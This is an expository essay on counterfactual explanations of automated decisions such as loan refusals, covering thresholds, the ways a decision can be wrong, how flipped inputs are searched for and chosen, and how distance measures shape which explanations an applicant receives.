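# Counterfactual explanations as evidence against an automated decision

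## Automated decisions, counterfactual explanations and the ways a decision can be wrong

A counterfactual explanation of a computer model's decision about a person describes a changed input, usually close to the person's real one, for which the model would have made the opposite decision. In the stock example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, a lender refuses a borrower with an income of £30,000 and tells her that £45,000 would have been enough. Models now help to decide who gets a loan, who gets a job interview and which students are accused of cheating. Huang and Grote (2026) write in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that counterfactual explanations have become the standard way to make such decisions understandable to the people concerned.

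Counterfactual explanations appeal to people partly because they seem to give a refused applicant an argument. If a slightly different application would have succeeded, the refusal looks arbitrary, and the applicant may conclude that it was a mistake. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what counts as slightly different and, more fundamentally, on what it means for a decision to be a mistake.

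### One refused applicant

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) report an unusually small "flip", meaning an alternative input that reverses a model's decision. They trained a model on the German Credit data, a public collection of 1,000 loan records, 700 labelled as good credit risks and 300 as bad. For each applicant the model refused, they changed one entry of the application at a time and kept the smallest change that reversed the decision. The smallest of these was for an applicant who had asked for 1,344. The model would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382 and everything else had stayed the same.

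Her refusal came from a research model, not a bank. The model was a decision tree, a long chain of yes-or-no questions about the application. The researchers let it grow without limit as an example of overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in its training data. Her case still fairly illustrates what a refused applicant might hear.

Suppose a lender used this model and gave the applicant the explanation. She would learn only how the model treats an application she did not make. The result is strange, since a larger loan is normally harder to repay, and she may well feel that it proves something. But she still would not know how likely the lender thought she was to repay, what cutoff it used for approval, whether the figures on file are right, or whether people like her actually repay.

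### From features to a decision

A lending model takes features, which are recorded facts about an applicant such as the amount requested, the length of the loan and employment status, and predicts the probability that the applicant will repay. This probability is usually written p̂(x), where x stands for the features and the hat marks an estimate. The lender sets a decision threshold, τ, and the system approves the application when p̂(x) is greater than τ. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which refusal changes to approval. The requests for 1,344 and 1,382 lie on opposite sides of it.

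A small change to the inputs can flip a decision even when the estimated probability is far from the threshold τ. In many models the estimate changes gradually with the inputs, so a flip from a small change suggests that the estimate was close to τ. But a decision tree sorts applicants into groups and gives everyone in a group the same estimate, so adding 38 to a figure on the form can move an applicant from far below τ to far above it.

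Where a threshold comes from is easiest to see with a lender who cares only about profit. In the simplified bank of *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a loan of size s brings in interest of z·s if the borrower repays, and a default costs the whole sum s. With a repayment probability p, the expected gain is

p·z·s − (1 − p)·s,

which is positive whenever p is greater than 1/(1 + z). If the interest comes to 25 per cent of the loan, the bank should lend to anyone with a probability above 0.8. A figure from actual lending lies close to this. Lenders commonly asked for a credit score of 620 for prime-rate loans, according to *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), and 82 per cent of people at that score did not default on any account. A lender who breaks even there treats a loan to a defaulter as 82/18 times as costly as a missed loan to someone who would have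 repaid, or about four and a half times.

Other decisions call for different thresholds. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) expresses this generally by assigning a value to each combination of decision and true outcome. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes the familiar cutoff of 0.5 as a convention without a clear principle behind it, and notes that panels writing clinical guidelines generally recommend a different cutoff.

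Choosing a threshold therefore means judging how bad each kind of mistake is. Philosophers discuss such judgments in terms of inductive risk. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, explains this term of Carl Hempel's as the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Hempel distinguished four outcomes, which in lending are a loan to someone who repays, a refusal to someone who would have defaulted, a loan to someone who defaults, and a refusal to someone who would have repaid. Evidence about the applicant helps show which outcome is likely, but it cannot settle how much worse one mistake is than the other, so somebody has to decide that.

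The lender cannot avoid this choice by being careful. Douglas points out that a given statistical test only allows trading one kind of error against the other, and that reducing both requires a better test. A lender who raises the threshold τ will see fewer defaults but will also turn away more people who would have repaid.

Douglas's broader claim is that scientists, too, must weigh social consequences when they decide whether evidence is strong enough. This claim is controversial, and Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) reject it in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* But they distinguish scientific judgments from practical decisions, and refusing a loan is a practical decision, so a lender cannot use their argument in its defence.

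### What an explanation is for

Wachter and colleagues set three aims for explanations, from the standpoint of the person affected. An explanation should help her understand why the decision was made, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what she could change to get a better result later from the same model. They argued that counterfactuals can serve all three aims without disclosing how the model works internally, and that lenders and others should offer them whether or not the law requires it.

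Their modest account of why a counterfactual explains anything begins with a statement about a believer: if q were false, S would not believe p. Such a statement identifies what S's belief depends on, and it can be true even when the belief is silly. Their example is someone who thinks a person more trustworthy for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief but is no evidence of trustworthiness. Similarly, when a lending model refuses an applicant, the applicant can learn from the explanation what the refusal depended on, but not whether it should have depended on that.

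For the second aim, Wachter and colleagues offer one kind of case. An applicant who learns that she was refused because of low income may be able to object that the lender's information about her finances is inaccurate or incomplete. Her ground for objecting is the faulty record. The counterfactual shows her where to look, but if the record were correct, it would give her nothing to object to. Wachter and colleagues also remark that accurate decisions can go against a person, who may then do better to change her circumstances and apply again. But they do not explain when a contest based on a counterfactual should succeed, an omission that Freiesleben and colleagues complain about. Explaining this requires a definition of a wrong decision.

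### Three decisions about one person

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish the decision a person receives from two others she might have received. They start from the fact that the decision maker cares about but cannot observe. For a bank, this is whether the applicant would repay, written as y = 1 if she would and y = 0 if she would not. The normatively correct decision matches this fact, which means approving if y = 1 and refusing if y = 0. Here "normatively" means only that the decision agrees with the decision maker's own principle, in this case to lend to people who will repay, whether or not that principle is a good one.

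The bank cannot see y, so it has to decide from features. Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with features x repays. The epistemically correct decision is to approve if p(x) > τ and otherwise to refuse, because the evidence warrants that decision given the risk of error the bank has chosen to accept.

The bank does not know p(x) either. It has a model, p̂, fitted to past data, and a record of the applicant, x̃, which may contain mistakes. The actual decision is to approve if p̂(x̃) > τ. This decision can differ from the epistemically correct one because the estimate or the record is wrong, and it can differ from the normatively correct one even when both are perfect.

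Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. Three example refusals, with invented figures and a threshold of 0.8, show that neither error implies the other.

| Applicant | Would repay? | True probability p(x) | Model's estimate p̂(x̃) | Normatively correct | Epistemically correct | Actual |
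|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.70 | 0.70 | approve | refuse | refuse |
| B | yes | 0.86 | 0.74 | approve | approve | refuse |
| C | no | 0.86 | 0.74 | refuse | approve | refuse |

The bank refused all three applicants. Applicant A would have repaid, but the bank read her application correctly. B would also have repaid, and the bank misread B's application. The bank's estimate for C was also poor, but C would have defaulted.

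A's predicament is common, and a better model using the same features would not end it. Suppose a hundred applicants have identical features and a true repayment probability of 0.8, so that about eighty would repay and twenty would not. A lender whose interest comes to 30 per cent of the loan has a threshold of about 0.77 and approves all hundred. On loans of 1,000 each, it earns 24,000 from the eighty and loses 20,000 on the twenty. A lender whose interest comes to 15 per cent has a threshold of about 0.87 and refuses all hundred, because it would earn only 12,000 from the eighty and lose 20,000 on the twenty. Both lenders know the true probability and apply their own rule correctly, yet the first makes twenty normatively incorrect decisions and the second makes eighty. The eighty people wrongly refused could truthfully say that they would have repaid, but they could not show that the lender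 had misread their applications.

Nobody finds out afterwards which eighty they were, because a person who is refused a loan has no chance to repay it. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine an applicant who has all the observable evidence against them, but who later wins the lottery and repays. Refusing this person is normatively incorrect, but nobody could show that at the time. A challenge therefore mostly has to show that the lender misjudged the evidence or did not have enough of it.

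Epistemic correctness is always relative to the set of features the lender has. For example, suppose records of rent payments divide the hundred into sixty people with a repayment probability of 0.9 and forty with 0.65. The average is still 0.8, but the lender with the threshold of 0.87 should now approve the sixty. A refusal can therefore be correct given only the form, but incorrect once the applicant adds information that the form did not ask for.

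*Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) compared a widely used American credit score with a machine-learning model that draws on the same kind of credit-report information, using data from 2004 to 2015. It estimated that the score put 41 per cent of consumers into a risk category that did not fit their actual probability of default. In the "near prime" category, where 22 per cent of borrowers defaulted, the share was 70 per cent. The data are old, and a wrong category leads to a wrong decision only if the threshold falls between the estimated probability and the true one. Even so, the findings are reason enough not to presume that refusing a middling applicant was epistemically correct.

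### False records, barred reasons and bad rules

Some complaints fit these definitions easily. Huang and Grote describe a home buyer, Aisha, whom a bank refuses because its record shows too high a debt-to-income ratio. The recorded ratio is wrong because a clerk made an error, the formula was wrong, or the figures were out of date, so her record x̃ differs from her true features x. If a sound model would have approved her on the true ratio, the refusal was epistemically incorrect, and she can argue this without criticizing the model.

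Other complaints do not dispute the probabilities. A hiring model might reject a candidate whom it would have invited to an interview if he had been white. In a society where past discrimination has shaped the outcomes, race might improve the model's predictions, and the rejection could then be epistemically correct by the definition above. It would still rest on a reason that the employer is not allowed to use. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge such ethical grounds for complaint but set them aside because fairness researchers already discuss them at length. They add that when data reflect discrimination, the epistemically correct decision is itself a doubtful standard.

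A person may also object to the rule. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, give the example of a lending system that approves only people in continuous employment and counts any career break as an interruption. An applicant who took parental leave can challenge the refusal, the reasoning that led from her leave to the refusal, or the whole system for treating employment this way. She can do so even if her data are accurate and the system applied its rules faithfully. People can object to thresholds in the same way. A student might argue that a school which accuses people of cheating on thin evidence runs too high a risk of accusing the innocent. She would be disputing the school's choice of τ rather than its estimate of what she did.

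### Contesting, recourse and justification

Someone who is refused a loan and still wants it can contest the decision or seek recourse. Contesting the decision means demanding that somebody review or reverse it because something was wrong with it. Seeking recourse means changing her own situation so that a future decision comes out differently. Huang and Grote illustrate recourse with a job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her to the interview stage, and who can then plan to look for another internship. The two options differ in whether they aim to change a past or a future decision, but either can use information about the past or the future. An applicant might, for example, contest last month's refusal by pointing to a policy change that the institution has already approved for next year.

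An applicant who seeks recourse assumes that the model assessed her properly and works with it. An applicant who contests the decision suspects that it did not, and the institution may prefer that she find nothing, since an error could damage trust in it or expose it to liability. Huang and Grote therefore describe contesting as adversarial. Freiesleben and colleagues describe a more cooperative case, in which a bank has every reason to listen to an applicant who can show that she would repay, though they concede that many real settings are not like that.

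Advising an applicant and contesting a decision often call for different explanations. Leofante and colleagues object that methods which suggest what an applicant could change do not account for the possibility that the decision was incorrect, for instance because the data were wrong or incomplete. The features that matter most when contesting a decision, such as race or age, are also often ones that nobody can change, so they are useless as advice. Sometimes the same sentence can serve either purpose, as it might for the applicant who asked for 1,344. "Ask for 1,382" is easy advice to follow, but using it as a complaint would still require a premise about what was wrong with the refusal.

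Huang and Grote use "justification" to describe a whole system, meaning that an institution may defensibly use the model on everyone it deals with. This depends partly on the model's reliability, which experts establish from its track record, and partly on moral questions, such as whether the model treats groups fairly and whether the institution has the authority to decide in this way. Developers and institutions have the burden of proving that the system is justified. When a person contests a single decision, however, the burden of proof is hers, and she is usually a layperson who has to find the error herself.

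Justifying a system in general does not justify each of its decisions. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue and is right 95 per cent of the time. It places a vegan patient at high risk, which is reasonable in general because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But this patient has thalassemia, a condition in which people tend to have too much iron. He can accept that the model is reliable and still argue that his case is among the five per cent it gets wrong. Conversely, a model can harm a group unjustly without harming every member of it.

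### Enough for a review and enough for a reversal

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for how strong a person's grounds must be. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that the decision maker ought to open a review. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the original decision. How much evidence that takes depends on the social practice or the legal framework.

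Huang and Grote's own account of contesting requires only the lower standard. They count a request to correct a decision, reconsider it or rerun the procedure as a demand to revoke it. For simplicity, they assume that the decision is fully automated. If a human official had the last word, the official might misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one, so a challenge would also have to address the official's reasoning.

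Freiesleben and colleagues are mostly concerned with the higher standard. They ask what evidence should lead a decision maker, by its own principles, to reverse a decision, and errors that merely lie near the person do not qualify. Some of the apparent disagreement about the value of counterfactuals comes from this difference in standards. One can hold that a flip sometimes justifies a demand for review but does not, by itself, justify a reversal.

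For the applicant who asked for 1,344, the triggering standard requires a reason to think the model may well have gone wrong in her case. Under the stricter overturn standard, she would have to show that approval was the right decision on the application she actually made, or that the refusal broke a rule the lender must follow.

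## How the flipped input is found and who chooses it

Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual by adjusting the application until the model's output changes, while keeping the model's internal numbers, called weights, fixed. This resembles training in reverse, because during training a developer keeps past applications fixed and adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the recorded outcomes.

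### The search, step by step

Their method looks for the changed application x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the real application, x′ is the changed one, and f(x′) is the model's output for x′, which for a lender is the estimated probability of repayment. The target y′ is the output that the person running the search wants, such as a probability just above the threshold τ. It does not represent whether anyone actually repays. The squared term is large when the output is far from the target, and d(x, x′) measures how much the changed application differs from the real one. The weight λ controls how much the squared term counts relative to d(x, x′). Wachter and colleagues repeatedly solve for x′ and raise λ until the output is close enough to the target.

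An invented example shows why λ has to rise. A borrower earns £30,000, and the model's estimate for her is 0.50, rising by 0.01 for every extra £1,000 of income. The lender approves above 0.64, the search aims for 0.65, and each £10,000 of change counts as a distance of 1. With λ at 20, the best solution leaves her income at £30,000, because any change would add more to the distance than it would take off the penalty for missing the target. With λ at 50 the solution is £35,000, and with λ at 100 it is £40,000, both too low for approval. With λ at 1,000 it is £44,500, where the estimate is 0.645 and the lender would approve. Stopping the search at any of the three lower values would have given her a false explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) reviewed 39 papers that propose search methods, and most of these papers report "validity",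 the share of results that receive the wanted decision.

This kind of search moves downhill from a starting point, so it can get stuck in a dip that is not the lowest. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random points and keep the best result. They suggest that the other results can serve as alternative explanations.

In one worked case, researchers used data on American law students to train a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and score on the law school entrance exam. The network has 941 weights, far too many to explain to a student. Its output is scaled so that 0 is average. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a predicted result of −0.57. The search found that an exam score of 34.9, with everything else unchanged, would have raised the prediction to 0.

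Using a cruder distance measure, the search first set this student's race to −1, though only 0 and 1 are valid values in the data. When Wachter and colleagues restricted race to those two values, the search proposed a grade-point average of 8.4, although American averages normally stop at around 4. The objective doesn't specify which applications are possible, so somebody has to add that information.

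### Other ways to search

The search just described follows the slope of the model's output, so it does not work for a decision tree, whose output stays flat and then jumps. The simplest alternative is a brute-force search that changes one feature at a time, which is how Freiesleben and colleagues found the flip at 1,382.

Searching one feature at a time gives explanations that are easy to understand, but it misses flips that need two changes together. A slightly higher income and a slightly shorter loan might together be enough for approval when neither is alone. The German Credit data have 20 features, which make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of all sizes, without counting the different amounts by which each feature could change.

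Researchers cannot test every possible input, so they use shortcuts. Verma and colleagues describe genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary and recombine promising candidates and need only the model's outputs. They also describe mathematical solvers, which can offer guarantees but need access to the model's internals and work only for certain kinds of model. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, most methods find a close input that flips the decision but do not guarantee that it is the closest. They think this matters less for contesting a decision than for recourse, where the person wants the easiest route to approval.

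Many later methods add terms to the original objective. Some penalize changing many features, and some penalize applications unlike any in the training data. Others return several flipped inputs and reward differences among them, so the person has a choice. Many also rule out changes to features a person cannot alter. If age is one of those features, the search cannot show that age made a difference.

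Most of these methods can return an application that nobody ever made. The alternative is to find a real person with similar features who received the opposite decision. FACE, one method in the review, finds the shortest path through existing data points to one with the wanted decision.

A real neighbour proves that such an applicant can exist. If the lender approved this neighbour, it may also know whether she repaid, which it cannot know about an invented applicant. But one person's repayment is weak evidence about a probability, and the nearest real applicant may not be near. Freiesleben and colleagues consider real neighbours a reasonable choice but worry about privacy. Telling a refused applicant about her neighbour's income and debts would reveal another person's data.

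### What the result is about

Anyone with access to the system can check a counterfactual by submitting the changed application and reading the output. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) cites this as an advantage of the approach.

A counterfactual is easy to test because it describes only the model's output. The search objective contains that output, the real application, a target, a distance and λ. It leaves out the true probability that the applicant will repay and whether she would actually repay. The model was trained on repayment records, but the search does not use them and would run just as well on a model trained on scrambled records.

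*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) tested a different type of explanation from counterfactuals, one that scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The researchers trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96 per cent accuracy, then trained the same classifier on random labels. The explanations for the two were hard to tell apart, so a clear and plausible explanation is poor evidence that a model has learned anything true.

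### Many true explanations of one refusal

With a common type of model, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in the German Credit data. These explanations can all be true at once. For example, a higher income, a shorter loan, or a smaller change to both could each have been enough to change the decision.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision. This is a more serious problem for explanations that rank features by importance than for counterfactuals. Two ranking methods can give conflicting results with no fact to settle which is right, whereas a counterfactual is either true or false of the model. But many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, so whoever selects among them has a lot of control over what the applicant learns.

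Aisha is the home buyer whose bank recorded her debt-to-income ratio wrongly. If the bank told her what ratio would have been low enough, she could see that hers already was and that something had gone wrong. If it told her instead that a larger deposit would have been enough, that might be equally true, but the error would stay hidden. Huang and Grote point out that nothing guarantees she will get the useful explanation. To catch such errors, they recommend the much simpler method of showing applicants their records and asking whether they are correct.

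The available explanations also depend on which model the lender picked. Bordt and colleagues generated a varied set of counterfactuals for a typical person using a boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They tested the same counterfactuals on a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features. Both models had made the same decision about that person, but fewer than half of the counterfactuals reversed the logistic regression's decision.

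The contrast was sharper on the breast cancer data. A linear model had many flips that changed a single variable, while a random forest, which combines the outputs of many trees, had no such flips. The two models had similarly low error rates. A lender's choice between two equally accurate models therefore also determines which explanations its applicants can receive.

### When the lender picks the explanation

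Bordt and colleagues point out that a bank that has to explain a refusal to a customer who may challenge it has an incentive to give an explanation that is hard to use against it. The bank might resist that incentive in a long relationship, because customers who caught it misleading them would stop trusting it, but a refused applicant often gets one explanation and never deals with the bank again.

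Sullivan and Kasirzadeh warn of the practice named in the title of their paper *Explanation Hacking* (2024). Huang and Grote describe it as a decision maker choosing, from the many available counterfactuals, those that serve its own interests. The decision maker can do this without saying anything false. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that explanations should aim at understanding instead of only offering the person something feasible to do. On this view, a lender should give the explanation that best shows why it refused the loan.

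Huang and Grote doubt that knowing the main reason for a refusal is enough for someone who wants to contest it. That reason may be unobjectionable while some forbidden consideration also made a difference, and an applicant who hears only the main reason will not learn about the forbidden one. Huang and Grote also argue that a person should be free to rely on any change to the input that flips the decision, not just the smallest, because what counts as the smallest depends on a debatable measure of similarity.

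A lender could also tamper with the search. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed how to do this by exploiting the tendency of downhill searches to get stuck. They trained models for which a search starting from a person's real data ended at a flipped input far from that data, while a search starting from slightly altered data found a much closer one.

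In the loan example, an ordinary search gave similar results for men and women, so an auditor would have seen nothing wrong. But when the men's recorded age was changed by half a year, the same search found much smaller changes that would get them approved. Across data sets on loans and violent crime, the changes found this way were 2 to 20 times smaller, and the models lost no accuracy.

Slack and colleagues showed what a dishonest lender could do, but did not report that any lender had done it. Even with this manipulation, the distant flip that a woman received would still have been a true statement about the model, but she could not have trusted the suggestion that a much smaller change would not have been enough. Slack and colleagues found that the search became harder to manipulate when they added random noise to its starting point, let it vary fewer features, or used a simpler model.

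A lender that does not want to mislead anyone may still prefer to withhold advice. Chen and Vorobeychik (2025), in *To Give or Not to Give?*, analysed a decision maker choosing whether to tell people how to reverse an unfavourable outcome. Such advice can benefit both sides, but it also helps people who would rather manipulate their data than improve their situation, especially if they share what they learn. Chen and Vorobeychik show that a rational decision maker will therefore often withhold the advice, which leaves people worse off, particularly those in sensitive groups. Subsidies for recourse made the decision maker more willing to provide it.

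Their analysis concerns recourse, but the lender's reluctance should be at least as strong when the applicant wants to contest the decision, because the same information could help her expose an error as well as help people game the system.

### When the applicant picks the question

Huang and Grote's remedy is to let the affected person choose the inputs. She would submit several changed versions of her own application and see the model's decision on each. Freiesleben and colleagues propose something similar, called what-if access, in which she would specify a limited set of relevant inputs and see the estimated probability as well as the decision for each. They propose it mainly to let people find out whether correcting an error in their record would change the result.

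Bordt and colleagues give another reason to prefer querying the model to relying on supplied explanations. An outside examiner needs to be able to query the model to check whether an explanation fits it, and once she can do that, she may as well ignore the explanation and run her own tests. They add that researchers still need to find out how much querying alone can establish.

An applicant can use a few queries to estimate the income at which the model's decision changes. Suppose the borrower who earns £30,000 submits an application with an income of £62,000, and the model approves it. She can then try £46,000, halfway between the two, and keep halving the gap between the highest income that fails and the lowest that succeeds. Five such queries narrow a gap of £32,000 to £1,000. She does not need to know how the model works or see a probability.

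This works well if every income above the approval point is also approved. It is less reliable for a model like the overgrown decision tree that refused the applicant who asked for 1,344, because such a tree can switch between refusal and approval several times as one number rises. That applicant would also have had little reason to try a larger loan, and like most people would probably have tried a smaller one. The automated search found 1,382 because it was not limited to changes that seemed sensible. An applicant can use her own questions to test a suspicion she already has, but an automated search is better at finding something she would never have suspected, so she would be best served by having both.

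She may also not know which suspicions are worth testing. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with an unexplained headache who knows her own habits but not which of them matter. They suggest that a case worker could help her as a good physician would, by knowing what to ask, drawing on knowledge of the model, the law and earlier disputes. The lender could also publish a summary of the features that most affect the model's output on average, which would help people decide where to begin.

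When queries are limited, Huang and Grote suggest either testing the most plausible suspicions first or spreading the queries across different kinds of feature, such as finances and behaviour. Neither strategy guarantees success. Two features can matter in combination when neither matters alone, so a thorough check has to test every combination as well as each feature alone. That takes seven queries for three suspect features with one alternative value each, and 1,023 for ten.

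### What the queries would cost

Lenders worry that people could use the answers to copy the model. How real this risk is depends on what each answer contains. In a logistic regression with k features, the estimate satisfies

log(p̂/(1 − p̂)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ,

where b and the w's are the model's weights. Every query that returns an exact probability gives one equation in k + 1 unknowns, so k + 1 well-chosen queries reveal the whole model. For 20 numerical features that is 21 queries. A limit of five per person would stop a single applicant but not five applicants who pooled their answers.

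More complicated models take more queries to copy, and an answer that gives only the decision reveals much less than a probability does. But without the probability, an honest applicant would not learn whether she had narrowly missed the threshold or fallen far short of it.

Privacy is a separate concern, because people can sometimes infer sensitive information from a model's answers. Huang and Grote note that researchers are developing ways to protect it, but that these work only if the number of queries is limited. But each extra query gives the applicant a better chance of finding useful evidence. Huang and Grote would resolve this conflict based on what is at stake in the decision, which suggests allowing more queries for a mortgage than for a store card.

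Gaming is a weaker objection to contesting a decision than to seeking recourse. An applicant who challenges last month's refusal has already submitted her application, and the lender can require evidence for any correction. But she, or people she tells, could still game later applications. Huang and Grote add that already privileged people tend to be better placed to exploit knowledge of the model, so openness about it could increase inequality over time.

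Other objections concern the expense of the case workers, the protection of the lender's trade secrets, and an alleged double standard, since institutions that rely on human judgment do not normally have to reveal this much. Some critics would abandon individual explanations and have independent bodies test the models for safety or study their effects on society. Huang and Grote object that this takes the matter out of the affected person's hands. They leave open how much of a burden is worth accepting to avoid that.

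Allowing a few queries with yes-or-no answers looks easiest to defend. The risks of copying and of privacy loss grow with the number of answers and their detail, while an applicant with a definite suspicion may need only one or two. The case worker would be of little use to her if he reported to the lender. His time may also be the largest expense, and limiting queries would not reduce it much, since he would spend most of it deciding what to ask.

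## Choosing the distance measure and the size of the neighbourhood

An applicant who complains that a nearly identical application would have succeeded has to say what she means by nearly identical. Freiesleben and colleagues make this precise with an epsilon-neighbourhood, the set of all inputs closer to the applicant's own than a chosen distance ε. If x̃ is her recorded application and z is any other application, the set is

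{z : ‖z − x̃‖ < ε},

where the double bars stand for the distance between the two. With one feature, such as income, the neighbourhood is a range of values on either side of hers. With two features it can be a disc and with three a ball, so mathematicians use the name epsilon-ball for any number of features.

Using this definition requires choosing which features count, how to put them on a common scale, and how large to make ε. Any of these choices can change whether a flip falls inside the neighbourhood. The applicant who asked for 1,344 would have needed to ask for 38 more for the decision to flip. Freiesleben and colleagues divided the 38 by the standard deviation of the amounts in the data and report a distance of 0.0137. As a share of her own request, the same change is 0.028, about twice as far. Leaving the amount out of the comparison would make the distance between the two applications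 zero.

### Putting features on one scale

Incomes run to tens of thousands of pounds and loan lengths to a few dozen months, so adding up raw differences makes little sense. In Wachter and colleagues' work on law students, a search using raw differences proposed an impossible grade-point average of 8.4 for one student. It counted one grade point the same as one exam point, although a grade point is a much larger difference. When they adjusted each feature for how widely it varies, the search returned a grade-point average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1 for the same student.

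The usual adjustment divides each change by the feature's standard deviation, which measures how far people typically are from the average. The standard deviation squares these distances, so a few extreme values can inflate it. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest dividing instead by the median absolute deviation, which is the median of people's distances from the feature's median value. They call this a sensible first choice that users should refine for their own subject and task.

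Both adjustments are reasonable, but the nearest flip can depend on which one is used. Suppose a lender has records of five earlier applicants. It refuses a new applicant but would have approved them with £10,000 more income or a loan 12 months shorter.

| | Income | Length of loan |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier applicants | £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £35,000, £140,000 | 12, 24, 36, 48, 60 months |
| Standard deviation | £45,300 | 17 months |
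| Median absolute deviation | £5,000 | 12 months |
| Change needed for approval | £10,000 more | 12 months less |
| Distance in standard deviations | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Distance in median absolute deviations | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The higher income is the nearest flip when distance is measured in standard deviations, but the shorter loan is nearest when it is measured in median absolute deviations. Another applicant's salary can determine which explanation the new applicant receives. If the fifth applicant had earned £40,000 instead of £140,000, the standard deviation of income would have been £7,100, the income flip would have been at a distance of 1.41, and the shorter loan would have been nearest on both measures.

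This counts in favour of the median absolute deviation, which would have stayed at £5,000. But if more than half of all applicants share the same value, for example because most have never defaulted, the median absolute deviation is zero. Dividing by it is then impossible, so someone has to choose another number by hand.

Verma and colleagues list other options, including distances based on a feature's cumulative distribution, which is the share of people at or below each value. Such a distance can measure a rise in income by how many people have incomes between the old figure and the new one. An extra £10,000 then adds a lot of distance in the middle of the income range, where many people have similar incomes, and very little near the top.

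Distance measures also differ in how they combine changes in several features. Suppose one flip needs changes of 3 and 4 units in two features, and another needs a change of 6 units in one. Manhattan distance adds the changes, which gives 7 for the first flip and 6 for the second. Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance, gives 5 and 6, so the order reverses. Wachter and colleagues prefer Manhattan distance largely because it tends to produce explanations that change few features, which people find easier to follow. That is a good reason when the aim is to communicate, but it has no bearing on whether two applicants are alike.

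### Categories coded as numbers

Some features, such as employment status, have no natural scale. Before training their models, Freiesleben and colleagues converted every category in the German Credit data to a whole number. If a lender codes "employee" as 0, "retired" as 1, "self-employed" as 2 and "unemployed" as 3, an employee is three times as far from an unemployed person as from a retired one. Listing the categories in a different order would change these distances without changing anything about the people. This problem doesn't affect the flip at 1,382, which changes only an amount.

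A common remedy is to count any difference in category as 1 and no difference as 0. The order of the codes then no longer matters, but the lender still has to decide how large a difference in income should count the same as a change from employee to self-employed. A statistical formula can produce a figure, but it cannot show that the figure is right for judging loans.

### How many people have a flip within reach

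Freiesleben and colleagues build their counterexamples on a problem with a single feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A person's true probability of repaying equals the feature, and the threshold τ is 0.5. They give the decision maker a faulty model. A perfect model would approve everyone above 0.5 and refuse everyone else, so every decision would be epistemically correct.

With ε at 0.1, a change of at most ε would reverse the decision for everyone between 0.4 and 0.6. That is one applicant in five, and the lender has misjudged none of them. In general the share is 2ε, so it is 2 per cent with ε at 0.01, half of all applicants with ε at 0.25, and practically everyone with ε at 0.5. If twice as many applicants were near the threshold, the share for a small ε would double.

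A larger ε therefore finds more flips, but the ones it adds are weaker evidence. With ε at 0.1, a refused applicant whose chance of repaying is 0.41 can compare herself with an approved one just above 0.5. She could argue that a difference of about nine percentage points is too small to justify opposite decisions. With ε at 0.4, an applicant at 0.11 could make the same comparison, but few people would accept that the two applicants deserve the same decision.

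Requiring near neighbours always to receive the same decision can prevent a lender from having any threshold, however small ε is. Suppose a line of applicants runs from 0 to 1, each closer than ε to the next. If every adjacent pair had to receive the same decision, everyone in the line would have to receive it. A lender that approves some of these applicants and refuses others must therefore decide differently for some near neighbours.

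It also matters when people choose ε. An applicant with a flip at distance 0.3 has reason to propose an ε of 0.4, and her lender has reason to propose 0.2. To settle on a size, they need grounds that neither of them invented after seeing the flip.

### A similarity measure agreed for the task

One possibility is to agree in advance on how similar any two applicants are. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, built a theory on the principle that a decision maker should treat similar people similarly, which computer scientists now call individual fairness. They assume a measure d(x, y) of how different two people are for the task at hand, where 0 means no relevant difference. In the version where 1 means completely different, their requirement for a yes-or-no decision comes to

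|P(approve x) − P(approve y)| ≤ d(x, y).

Mathematicians call this kind of limit a Lipschitz condition. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) uses a slightly looser version, which lets the difference in chances exceed the distance by a small fixed amount.

The condition is about chances because Dwork and colleagues let the decision maker use a lottery. An ordinary threshold violates the condition whenever two people less than 1 apart fall on opposite sides, because one is certain to be approved and the other is certain to be refused. Nobody has to choose an ε in this framework, because the permitted difference in treatment grows gradually with the distance.

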